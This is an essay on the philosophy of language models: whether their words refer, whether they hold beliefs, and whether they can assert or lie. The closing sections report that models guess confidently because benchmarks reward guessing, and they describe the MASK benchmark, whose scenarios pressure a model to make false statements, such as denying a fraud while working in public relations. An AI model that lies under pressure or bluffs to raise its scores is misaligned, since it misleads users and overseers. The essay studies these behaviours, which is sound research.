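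1. A patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He comes to believe that he also has it in his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints.
2. Now imagine that the patient's body and personal history are exactly the same, but that the people around him use "arthritis" more widely, for a range of ailments that includes the one in his thigh.
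3. In this imagined situation, Burge concludes, the patient probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all. His beliefs are about a different condition, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* calls "tharthritis", and he may be right that he has it in his thigh.

These cases show that people can misreport a belief because of facts they don't know. A traveller from Earth to Twin Earth in 1750 might say that the people there believe water quenches thirst. By Putnam's reasoning the report would be false, and neither the traveller nor the inhabitants could have found this out for about fifty years. A visitor to the community with the wider usage could make a similar mistake about the patient.

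### What the duplicates have in common

Internalists point out that Oscar and his duplicate do the same things for what look like the same reasons. Both go to the well when thirsty. Internalists can say that the two share a thought about the clear, drinkable liquid found nearby, and that this shared content explains their behaviour. On this view, the chemistry affects only which liquid the thought picks out. They can also say that Burge's patient has his own idea of arthritis, on which it can occur in the thigh, and is mistaken only about what the English word means.

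The second reply does not fit how the patient reacts. If he were wrong only about a word, he could tell the doctor that he had been right about his thigh. In the philosopher Michael McKinsey's retelling, he accepts the doctor's correction. Putnam's elm case is also a problem for the idea of a shared description. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet when he said "elm," he referred to elms, because other people in his community could tell the difference.

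The first reply is stronger, but it does not solve the problem with reports. An internalist can hold that the duplicates' inner states have the same content and still accept that the sentence "Oscar believes there is water in the well" is about H₂O.

Exact duplicates of people exist only in thought experiments, but exact duplicates of a language model's state are easy to produce. Suppose workers at two companies, each with a different Chen, paste in the same one-line memo, "Chen has moved the meeting to Thursday", and ask in the same words when the meeting is. Two instances with the same weights then process the same text and compute the same activations. If models have beliefs and externalism is true, the two instances have beliefs about different people, and no probe of their activations could detect the difference. An internalist would say that the two instances believe the same thing.

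### Why text alone seemed not to be enough

Before externalism can help, though, a model's words have to refer to something. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form, meaning the marks or sounds of a language, cannot learn meaning. They defined meaning as a relation M between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

The relation M pairs expressions, from the set E, with the intents, from the set I, that people can use them to convey. One pair might match the words "Open the window!" with the intent to get a certain window opened. Training text supplies only the expressions, and Bender and Koller concluded that it does not contain enough information to learn M.

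Bender and Koller illustrated this with an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. It becomes very good at predicting their replies, then cuts the cable and takes the place of one of them. It can handle small talk. But when the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only answer with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it doesn't know what coconuts and ropes are. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

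This forecast has failed, since today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and catapults. They can do so partly because a word's meaning affects where it occurs, so the statistics of text carry a lot of information about meaning. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, mentions a well-known early example in which a model was trained on plain text, and its numbers for "king" differed from those for "queen" in roughly the way that those for "man" differed from those for "woman". But this only relates words to other words. A system could learn that no queen is a king without its word "queen" referring to anybody, so the forecast's failure doesn't settle the question about reference.

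### Inheriting a name

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer that a model's training data are more than bare strings, because people have already used these words to refer to things. In their example, ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a student called Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants' pattern is meaningless, but Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result.

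Luke had never heard of Peano until he read one mistaken sentence about him. His only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. "Peano" in his message still refers to Peano, because Luke picked up the name from people whose use of it traces back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that referring to a thing doesn't require experience of it or true beliefs about it. A model's lack of contact with Peano therefore doesn't prevent its use of "Peano" from referring to him.

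This contradicts Bender and Koller less directly than it may seem to. They argued that a model could not learn what its words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words might refer to things even if the model could never learn which things, just as Luke uses a name while being wrong about whose it is.

Mandelkern and Linzen think the real question is whether a model belongs to the community whose use of "Peano" goes back to the man. Models look like members because they use language in ordinary ways, but a speaker may also need certain intentions. Luke needn't intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs about Peano, since that would be Gödel. But he may need at least an implicit intention to use the name as others do. Children seem to have such intentions before they can describe them, whereas ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have them.

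They end with the case of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and sentences about Peano. Most people would say that his words refer to things outside the chamber. The case is good evidence that isolation does not rule out reference, but it is weaker evidence about models. Izzy is a human being who presumably wants to get out, so readers may be assuming he has the same intentions that are in doubt for a model.

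### Consumers of names

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that externalism doesn't fully describe how a model's words refer. A history of use may explain how those words are connected to what people said earlier, but not what part the model plays in using them. Grindrod fills in some of the missing detail from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who thought that every name comes with a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers can recognise the thing and interact with it, and they add what they learn to the practice. Consumers, such as everyone who uses the name "Aristotle" today, rely on information that came from producers.

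Grindrod argues that language models are only consumers. They can answer questions about Aristotle and rephrase or expand on the answers, so they have evidently stored the relevant information. Grindrod partly agrees with the sceptics, accepting that models take no part in the activity that keeps a name attached to its bearer. If every producer disappeared, models could go on using "Birmingham", but they could not keep the information about the city up to date.

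If referring to something also requires intentions, stored information is not enough for a model to do it. Saul Kripke, whose account of names Mandelkern and Linzen draw on, held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor when calling the animal. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later conversation might settle which practice a speaker was using. That could work for a name that two people share, if the next few sentences show which of them is meant. It is less clear how it would work for a single isolated sentence.

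### Libraries and invented names

Lederman and Mahowald examine the view that a model is like a library, which passes on what people have written and believes none of it. They call this view bibliotechnism and develop it from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's description of models as a cultural technology. If the view is right, a model's words can have only derivative meaning, which they inherit from words produced by someone with beliefs and intentions. Photocopies have derivative meaning. If a photocopier accidentally copies a page about Shakespeare, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare.

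Models also write new sentences, and Lederman and Mahowald use simpler programs to show that these sentences could have derivative meaning too. One copies single words at random from a collection of texts. The word "Shakespeare" in its output refers to Shakespeare, but if its words happen to form a sentence, that sentence is as meaningless as one the wind makes in sand. Another swaps the names in real sentences. When it turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", the new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original.

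In their view, language models preserve intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the text using the conventions of English. Whether a model writes intelligible text or gibberish depends on which it was trained on. The library view holds up well to this point.

Invented names are harder to explain if a model's words inherit their reference from its training data. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts using only the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training data if nobody there used it for him. In their second example, a model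 draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them, and describes the picture using those names.

A defender of the library view could look for a person whose intentions give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

| Whose intentions might fix the reference | Lederman and Mahowald's objection |
| --- | --- |
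| People who gave feedback in posttraining | Models without this feedback could probably do the task well enough too |
| The model's creators | Another team could have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could have produced the same prompt |
| The reader | A frog whose croak sounded like "rain", and who croaked only before rain, would be using an English word |

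Lederman and Mahowald think that if models lack intentions, the reader is the most promising candidate for what makes a model's new name refer to something. But this explanation would still have to show why a frog's croak is not a word. If models have intentions, no new explanation is necessary. On Kripke's standard theory, people introduce a name by intending to refer to something with it, and a model with intentions could do the same. They therefore take novel reference as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least as interpretationists understand them.

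The evidence is fairly weak. The description of Marion Starlight also comes close to fitting Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. Someone could test for an intention by branching the conversation many times after the description and asking the model in each branch whom it had in mind. If it always answered "Robespierre", an intention would be a good explanation. If it sometimes answered "Saint-Just", there might have been no fact about whom the name referred to until the model answered.

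A defender of the library view could also say that "Marion Starlight" is short for "the person who did these things". All the words in that description have derivative meaning, so the name would need no other source of meaning. Lederman and Mahowald could fairly ask what makes the name short for the description if nobody intended it to be. The picture avoids the difficulty about identity, but its parts are in the model's own context window. Even if the model can name them, that does not show how its words refer to anything outside the text.

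The last step, from novel reference to belief, depends on Kripke's theory of how names begin. Someone who doubts that models have intentions could revise that theory, or deny that the invented names refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the second option. For an interpretationist, the consistent estimates and bets that Smolin and Wilder found are better evidence, and they don't depend on any theory of names.

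### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's words refer to anything. They argue that an output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had the right kinds of intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their defence of the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners naturally understood it differently. They then extend the point to all words. Any string of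 letters could mean countless things under different conventions, and the speaker's attitudes help to determine which conventions apply. These attitudes can be implicit, so a child can have them.

They defend the second premise by arguing that a model has no way to represent what words mean. It receives numbered tokens that often don't match whole words, and "bat" gets the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing identifies its data as language. The model learns only to predict tokens, so at most it has beliefs about which tokens go together.

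The claim about "bat" is true only of the numbers at the start of processing. The layers then adjust those numbers to the context, so a model can tell the two uses apart. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument, which is that telling two uses apart does not settle what either use is about. But on their own account, implicit beliefs are inner units that correspond to things and vary systematically with the properties of those things. Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that Llama 2 models represent roughly where cities are looks like evidence of such units. The second premise therefore needs more support than a description of how models are built and trained.

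Externalists are more likely to attack the first premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, but they insist, as Kripke did, that he must intend to defer to other speakers. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever disagreed in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*. They argued that philosophers had built theories of reference around human beings and should not assume that every part of those theories applies to machines. They proposed that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of the information it received in training, even if it has no attitudes. They now hold that models have ordinary beliefs and intentions, so they would also reject the second premise.

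Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the dominant source of the name in the training data, then when a model outputs another Muhammad's credit score, the name would refer to the boxer. This is a good objection to a theory that assigns one source to each name, but it would be less damaging if the source could vary with the model's activations, which differ between a conversation about boxing and one about credit. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that effects do not generally represent their causes, so Cappelen and Dever still have to explain what makes this causal link different.

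Some internalists argue that a model's words can have meaning without any links to the world. On their view, the meaning of "and" comes from its role in reasoning. Someone who means "and" by a word infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of A and B from "A and B". A model can follow this pattern. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow it too, if it switches on only when both of its inputs are on. The pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if A and B can be true or false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's sentences cannot be.

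That reply works only if they have already shown that the sentences express nothing, so it doesn't independently support their conclusion. An internalist could add that a whole language has far more structure than one switch, and that few other things would fit all of it. But even a rich structure could not distinguish water from XYZ, because the words on the two planets are related to one another in the same way.

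Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar case against Lederman and Mahowald. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but a very different interpretation. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs as a model trained on English. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility. An externalist can accept the case but argue that the two models are like Oscar and his duplicate, who are the same inside but have different histories. Each model could then inherit the meanings of the community whose texts it learned from.

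If the outputs are meaningless, their usefulness needs an explanation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it. A reader who has asked whether any mammals can fly will take "bat" in the answer to mean the animal, and will learn something true. This explains how people can learn from chatbots whether or not the outputs have meaning, so their usefulness is not evidence for either side.

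### What pictures and tools change

Many current models also process images, and many can use tools. Bender and Koller's argument was about systems trained only on form, so it does not apply directly to these models. Evans's distinction suggests that such a model could also become a producer for some names. Suppose a chatbot finds a file in a shared folder, names it "the March draft", and tells several people that it is out of date. The chatbot can reopen the file, check it, and correct what it said. Those people are now consumers of a name that the chatbot introduced and can keep attached to the file.

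A photograph of a dog with the caption "Rex" gives a model another causal link to Rex, but that link alone does not make the model a producer, because a producer must also be able to recognise Rex again and learn more about him. A model with a camera and a lasting memory might be able to do both, but a model that receives one picture in one conversation would still depend on what other people say about the dog.

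To extend their objection to models with cameras, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to identify something that human brains do with their signals and these models do not. They could point out that a network turns images into lists of numbers too, and can no more detect that these come from a camera than that its tokens come from a language. But people can see dogs even though the signals in their optic nerves aren't labeled with their source either.

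Even if a model had cameras, the content of its states would still depend on outside facts. Oscar saw and drank water every day, but he could not tell by his senses whether it was H₂O or XYZ. A model trained on Earth's texts and then given a camera on Twin Earth would have learned the word "water" from texts about H₂O, but it would see lakes full of XYZ. An externalist would probably say that the model is mistaken when it first calls a lake "water". If it stayed for years and learned from the people there, its word might come to refer to XYZ without the model or anyone talking to it noticing the change.

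## Whether a model can assert, lie or be mistaken

People can say something true or false without asserting it. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone hasn't told anybody anything, and an actor who shouts that the castle is on fire hasn't lied. So a chatbot may never assert anything, even if its words refer to things in the world. If it doesn't, people can't fairly accuse it of lying, because lying requires asserting something.

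### Three accounts of assertion

In one tradition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces back at least to Kant, to assert something is to express a belief in it. Liars are a problem for this view because they assert things they don't believe. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish therefore held that a speaker expresses a belief if she intends her hearer to take her words as a reason to think she has it. Max Black and Donald Davidson said only that a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it.

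Experiments on probes and on behaviour give some support to the idea that a chatbot has beliefs to express, but much less to the idea that it has intentions about what its hearers will think. Paul Grice's account of communication requires even more. Applied to assertion, it says that the speaker must intend the hearer to believe something, to recognise this intention, and to have that recognition as part of the reason for believing it. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that understanding other minds requires understanding causal relations, that models cannot understand these relations, and that they therefore cannot perform speech acts such as asserting. But Grice's conditions may be too strict even for people. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point to evidence that adults often converse using much cruder guesses about each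 other's minds.

The link between assertion and belief explains a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, yet it is absurd to assert. By asserting that it is raining, the speaker represents herself as believing it, and then she says she doesn't. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models detect this absurdity. They wrote 200 such sentences, attributed them to a speaker called Robin, and asked the models whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences more often than plain contradictions and less often than ordinary sentences, as people do.

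The researchers then changed the story so that Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding the second half as her own comment. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't, compared with 6 and 15 points for an ordinary sentence. Most of the models therefore distinguish asserting from reading aloud, but they don't seem to do it by thinking about Robin's state of mind. When Zheng and colleagues asked what Robin could say in various states of mind, and separately what state her words suggested she might be in, the answers didn't match. In their written reasoning, the models tended to recall Moore's paradox and apply a known rule. This is good evidence that models know a fact about assertion, but it doesn't show that they make assertions themselves.

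On another influential account, which Marsili examines in *The definition of assertion*, to assert something is to commit oneself to its truth. The speaker should then be ready to defend the claim with reasons, avoid contradicting it, and take it back if it turns out to be unsupported. Chatbots do all of these things to a considerable extent, so this account makes it easier to count them as asserting. But the models that Sokol and colleagues argued with took back correct claims that nobody had shown to be unsupported. A commitment should also last beyond the conversation. If a user complains in a new conversation a week later, that conversation may contain no record of the claim, and the chatbot may apologise just as readily for something it never said.

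The third account comes from Timothy Williamson, who defined assertion by a rule:

One must: assert p only if p has C.

Williamson holds that a speaker should assert something only if she knows it. This would explain why it seems wrong to tell someone flatly that her lottery ticket has lost when the only evidence is the odds. Other philosophers replace knowledge with truth, belief or justification. Suppose thieves have taken a woman's cat without her knowing, and she tells a friend that she has a cat at home. What she says is false, so she doesn't know it, but it seems proper for her to say it. Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher, Stella, who believes in creationism but tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, because she recognises that the evidence supports this. If Stella speaks properly, belief isn't required either. In the Moore experiment, the models' answers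 went against Lackey's view. When Robin's evidence supported a claim but she believed the opposite, they had her assert what she believed.

On Williamson's account, a speaker who breaks the rule has still made an assertion, so a chatbot that makes things up may still be asserting, but badly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) takes this view of a model that says "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. On this view, the model violates the norms of assertion by presenting itself as being in a position to know. But this assumes that the norms apply to the model. They don't apply to a talking clock that has stopped, even though it announces the wrong time in a grammatical sentence.

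### What a chatbot has to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) give two requirements for a system to be able to assert. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms that people enforce. Butlin and Viebahn think a model with only pretraining fails the first requirement, since its outputs are only supposed to be probable. A model trained further to be correct may meet that requirement, but they argue that it still fails the second.

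Williams and Bayne explain that a speaker can be sanctioned in this sense only if other people keep track of her credibility, she is sensitive to the fact that they do, and losing credibility is bad for her. Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and human ratings shape its dispositions during training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a current chatbot, since that would probably require it to be conscious or care about something. They compare it to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users press a button enough times to report wrong readings. The thermometer responds to the complaints, but nobody would say that they punish it.

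One might object that people can assert things when they have nothing to lose. A caller who tells the police where a body is buried has made an assertion, even if nobody can trace her. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that she is the kind of being people can sanction, even if they can't sanction her this time. It is harder to say whether a chatbot has to feel or care about anything for a loss of credibility to be bad for it. An interpretationist who attributes to the chatbot a desire to help might say that losing users' trust frustrates that desire. Even then, it is unclear who would suffer the loss, because users stop trusting a product by name, and the conversation that misled them may already be over.

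### Partial assertion

Williams and Bayne think there are too many considerations on both sides for a plain yes or no on whether chatbots can make assertions. Chatbots have been shaped to be informative, and they switch between what look like different speech acts, such as asking, warning, quoting and telling stories. People worry when a chatbot invents a fact in answer to a question but not when it does so in a short story, which suggests that they already distinguish its claims from its fictions. But there are doubts about whether a chatbot understands its words, has the beliefs and intentions that assertion requires, and is subject to the norms of assertion.

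They solve this by treating chatbots as "proto-asserters", which have only some features of assertion or have them only in part. They compare chatbots to toddlers. When parents ask a toddler what she did today, she says "zoo!" and they learn where she went. She may only partly understand the word, have little idea of what other people know, and not care about her reputation for honesty. She may start making assertions gradually, with no exact first day, in the same way that she learns to walk.

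Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that something can be a speech act to a degree, because a person has either promised or not. Williams and Bayne reply that the abilities behind assertion clearly develop by degrees. They cite truth probes as evidence that models have partly belief-like states. They also cite function vectors, internal states that can start or interrupt a task such as translation and so work a little like intentions. They don't claim that chatbots have the same strengths and weaknesses as toddlers. Chatbots have a better grasp of the norms of assertion, for instance.

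Williams and Bayne deny that the self-cleaning thermometer is a proto-asserter, because it can't defend its readings or switch to telling a story, and has nothing like abstract beliefs. If it had all of these, they think it would no longer seem obvious that it isn't one. "Proto-asserter" is a sensible description of chatbots, but it leaves open how far people may blame them. Parents correct a toddler who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, but they don't accuse her of breaking a rule about saying only what she knows.

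### Speaking for a company

Another way to avoid the problem is to say that somebody else makes the assertion. Philip Nickel compares a speaking machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. The girl says the words, but Nickel traces the request back to her father. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for whatever the system writes, so it is natural to say that the department is the speaker.

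A general-purpose chatbot is different, because no one at the company has seen or approved the answer it gives about Balzac. Williams and Bayne also use an argument from Butlin and Viebahn against the idea that proxies are exempt from the usual requirements for assertion. Someone who reads out a statement for her employer only passes it on, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers. A spokesperson who chooses her own words makes assertions about what her employer thinks, but to do so she needs the same beliefs and understanding as any other speaker.

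People often look for a proxy because they want to find somebody responsible. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that people can't make sense of their conversations with chatbots without attributing the speech to the chatbots, and suggests broadening the notion of responsibility accordingly. In law, a user who loses money by relying on a chatbot can't sue the chatbot. Wills writes in *Care for Chatbots* that one obstacle under Canadian and English negligence law is that a court must identify who made the statement. But a court could hold a company liable for a chatbot's answer without deciding that the company asserted it, as it could for a faulty thermometer.

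Institutions could also set a standard for the answers themselves. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, imagines a citizen asking a reliable chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. He argues that the chatbot should give a flat yes or no only if the answer comes with a certificate of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. This standard could apply whether or not the chatbot has anything to lose.

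### Make-believe and the chat game

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that nobody asserts anything when a chatbot replies. He accepts the usual arguments that its outputs are literally meaningless, but denies that its users are deluded. He thinks they are playing make-believe with the text as a prop, like a banana used as a dagger in a play. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, thought his secretary was deluded when she asked him to leave the room while she talked to the program. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was involved in the fiction, like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, and wanted privacy.

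People can learn facts through make-believe. Someone who imagines Italy as a boot can learn where Crotone is by hearing that it lies on the arch. Mallory says that people also treat a pocket calculator as answering their questions, and they gain knowledge because its outputs reliably match the right answers. People can play a similar game with a Ouija board, but its outputs don't have that reliability. The sentence "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, but a listener can still learn from it when to turn up.

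Williams and Bayne object that, on Mallory's view, a chatbot is no closer to being a speaker than a calculator is, only a better prop for pretence. Mallory could accept that the two work differently inside, since he allows that a network may contain representations even if its text means nothing. It is less clear that all users are pretending. A person who asks a chatbot when a film starts may rely on the answer as she would on a departure board, without pretending or mistakenly believing that someone has told her.

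Following Dennett, Frankish (2024) argues in *What are large language models doing?* that anyone who wants to predict a chatbot's replies has to attribute beliefs to it, and he attributes millions. But he credits it with only one basic desire, to play "the chat game". The player receives text from an unknown source and must produce replies that are cooperative by human standards, meaning suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On his account, a chatbot says that Balzac married in Berdychiv because that is a good move in the game, just as a chess computer makes its moves because it wants to play chess. He concludes that the chatbot doesn't assert, advise or warn, because it isn't trying to inform anybody.

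Frankish argues that a chatbot has no needs that communication could meet, and that one desire, to produce a cooperative reply, predicts everything it does. He says the same might well be true of people if observers had only their words to go on, but people also do many other things, and predicting those requires attributing more desires to them. His argument looks weakest here for newer systems, because a chatbot that searches a folder, repairs a file and then reports what it changed also does more than talk. If it goes back and corrects the file after finding an error in its own report, "it wants the user to have the right file" may predict that better than "it wants to produce a cooperative reply". Frankish could widen the game to include work on files, but if the game includes everything an assistant does, playing it starts to look like having a set of ordinary goals.

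### The charge of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lies. A liar misrepresents the facts or what he believes about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is trying to do. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that "bullshit" describes chatbots better than "lying" or "hallucinating", because both involve some concern with the truth. In their view, language models are designed to give the impression of representing the world accurately rather than to do so.

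Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Humphries (2022), in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, explains that soft bullshit is anything a speaker says without caring whether it is true, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive people about what the speaker is trying to do. Hicks and colleagues think that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, replies that models can bullshit but don't have to. She says a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, and that suitable guardrails can prevent this. By this test, the label applies to particular answers more than to models in general. A chatbot may search a folder before saying a report is missing, but make up the date of a battle.

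*When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* argues that the charge of bullshit is a category error, because Frankfurt was describing agents who can know things and language models are not such agents. This objection has some force against soft bullshit, since a thermometer doesn't care about the truth either, and we don't call its readings bullshit. Hicks and colleagues need a reason to count a chatbot as a careless speaker instead of something that doesn't speak at all. Whether their claim about design holds also depends on the stage of training.

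### Truth or fit with text

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask what would make a model's inner states correct. They assume for the sake of argument that these states represent the world, but not all representations are beliefs. If a man imagines that he is the head chef of a French restaurant when he isn't, that alone doesn't make his imagining defective. But if he believes it, his belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen.

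In pretraining, a model's state is working as it should if it helps to predict text, even if it misrepresents the world. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the states of a model with only pretraining are generally not beliefs, because their correctness is judged by how well they fit text and not by whether they are true.

Later training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, training keeps the states that contribute to truthfulness, and truth becomes part of what those states are for. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera could have a similar effect, and so could training text that somebody had selected for its truth. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough. They admit that raters reward what they believe to be true, so the connection with truth is indirect. A child's learning from her parents is indirect in a similar way, but raters may be strangers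 with no time to check an answer, and they may reward it because it sounds right, which parents don't usually do.

The same change affects whether a model ought to be consistent. People should avoid contradictions because they are trying to represent a world that contains none. A model that only has to match the internet has no reason to avoid them, because the internet contains many. Training for truthfulness gives it a reason, but the earlier training still favors matching the text. If a chatbot contradicts itself, it may be failing to be rational or succeeding in matching its training text, and Hofweber and colleagues say it is hard to tell which with present models.

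### One false answer about Balzac

Frankish asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married. It gave the right answer, Berdychiv in Ukraine. It also placed the bride in Berdychiv that day and recommended going there for a reader who wanted to see where her favourite author had married. On another trial, it gave the answer as Paris.

People might call this answer a mistake because it is false, because the model has a false belief, or because the model has failed to meet a standard that applies to it. The sentence "Balzac was married in Paris" is false no matter what produced it, unless Mallory is right that a chatbot's sentences mean nothing outside a game of make-believe.

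Whether the model had a false belief depends on what else it would have said and done. Suppose the network gave "Berdychiv" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1. About one conversation in ten would then start with the wrong city just because of the random draw. If the model named Berdychiv as soon as the user asked where the bride was, the false sentence would look like a slip of the tongue. If it put the bride in Paris and sent the reader there too, an interpretationist would have good reason to say this instance believed the falsehood, even if most other instances didn't.

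Whether it breached a standard depends on the standard. The answer fails the standard of truth. It needn't fail the standard of fit with text, because the network's probabilities could match its training text perfectly and the draw would still sometimes produce "Paris". A rule such as "say only what you know" can also condemn a true answer, if the model reached it by a lucky guess. This gives different verdicts in different versions of the case:

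| What happens | False sentence? | False belief? | Breach of a standard? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model draws "Paris" by chance, then goes back to Berdychiv | Yes | No | Of truth, but not of fit with text |
| It says "Paris" and builds on it | Yes | Yes, for an interpretationist | Of truth, and perhaps of fit with text |
| It guesses "Berdychiv" and happens to be right | No | No | Of the knowledge rule, if that applies to it |
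| A user asks for a story in which Balzac marries in Paris | Yes | No | No |

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of them at OpenAI, attribute models' tendency to give confident wrong answers instead of admitting uncertainty partly to pretraining. Some facts, such as the birthday of a little-known person, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

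The rest of the explanation is that tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy, as it is for a student in a multiple-choice exam. Developers who train and choose models to score well on such tests will get models that guess.

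Kalai and colleagues propose telling models the penalty for a wrong answer. If the instructions say to answer only when more than 75% confident, a wrong answer should lose three points. The expected score for answering with confidence c is then c − 3(1 − c), which is positive only when c is above 0.75. For the 10% guess it is −2.6. OpenAI's figures on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how misleading the usual score can be. Its o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered slightly fewer correctly, 22%, but it declined to answer about half the questions and was wrong on only 26%.

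This theory is about false sentences and doesn't require the model to believe its guesses, just as a student who guesses in an exam usually doesn't believe hers. Nor has the model breached the graders' standard, which made guessing the right thing to do. This complicates the hopeful part of Hofweber and colleagues' argument. Training that rewards right answers does make truth a goal, but if it never penalises wrong ones, it also teaches the model to produce sentences that it has little reason to think are true. A chatbot's user is more likely than an examiner to take a guess as an assertion, because the examiner knows that the student may be guessing.

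### Lying under pressure

Hofweber and colleagues use "lying" to mean asserting something contrary to what one believes. A liar who is wrong about the facts may therefore say something true by accident. To detect that a model is lying, researchers need to know what it believes as well as what it outputs.

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure a model's degree of belief from its own probabilities. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree (A) and all those that disagree (D):

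credence in p = A / (A + D)

Suppose a model agrees that Balzac was married in Berdychiv with probability 0.72, disagrees with probability 0.08, and otherwise avoids the question. Its credence is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.9. This method avoids treating the probability of a single word as a degree of belief, but it still relies on the model's answers. Hofweber and colleagues say that it captures only "revealed belief" and would not work for a model that lies.

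The MASK benchmark partly avoids this problem by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says in neutral settings. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues introduced it in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), with more than a thousand scenarios. In each one, they first give the model a reason to say something false. For example, it might be working in public relations for a festival whose organiser committed fraud, and have to say whether customers were cheated. They then ask about the same fact in several ways in neutral settings to find out what the model believes. They count the statement made under pressure as a lie if the neutral answers are consistent and contradict it, but they don't count avoiding the question as a lie.

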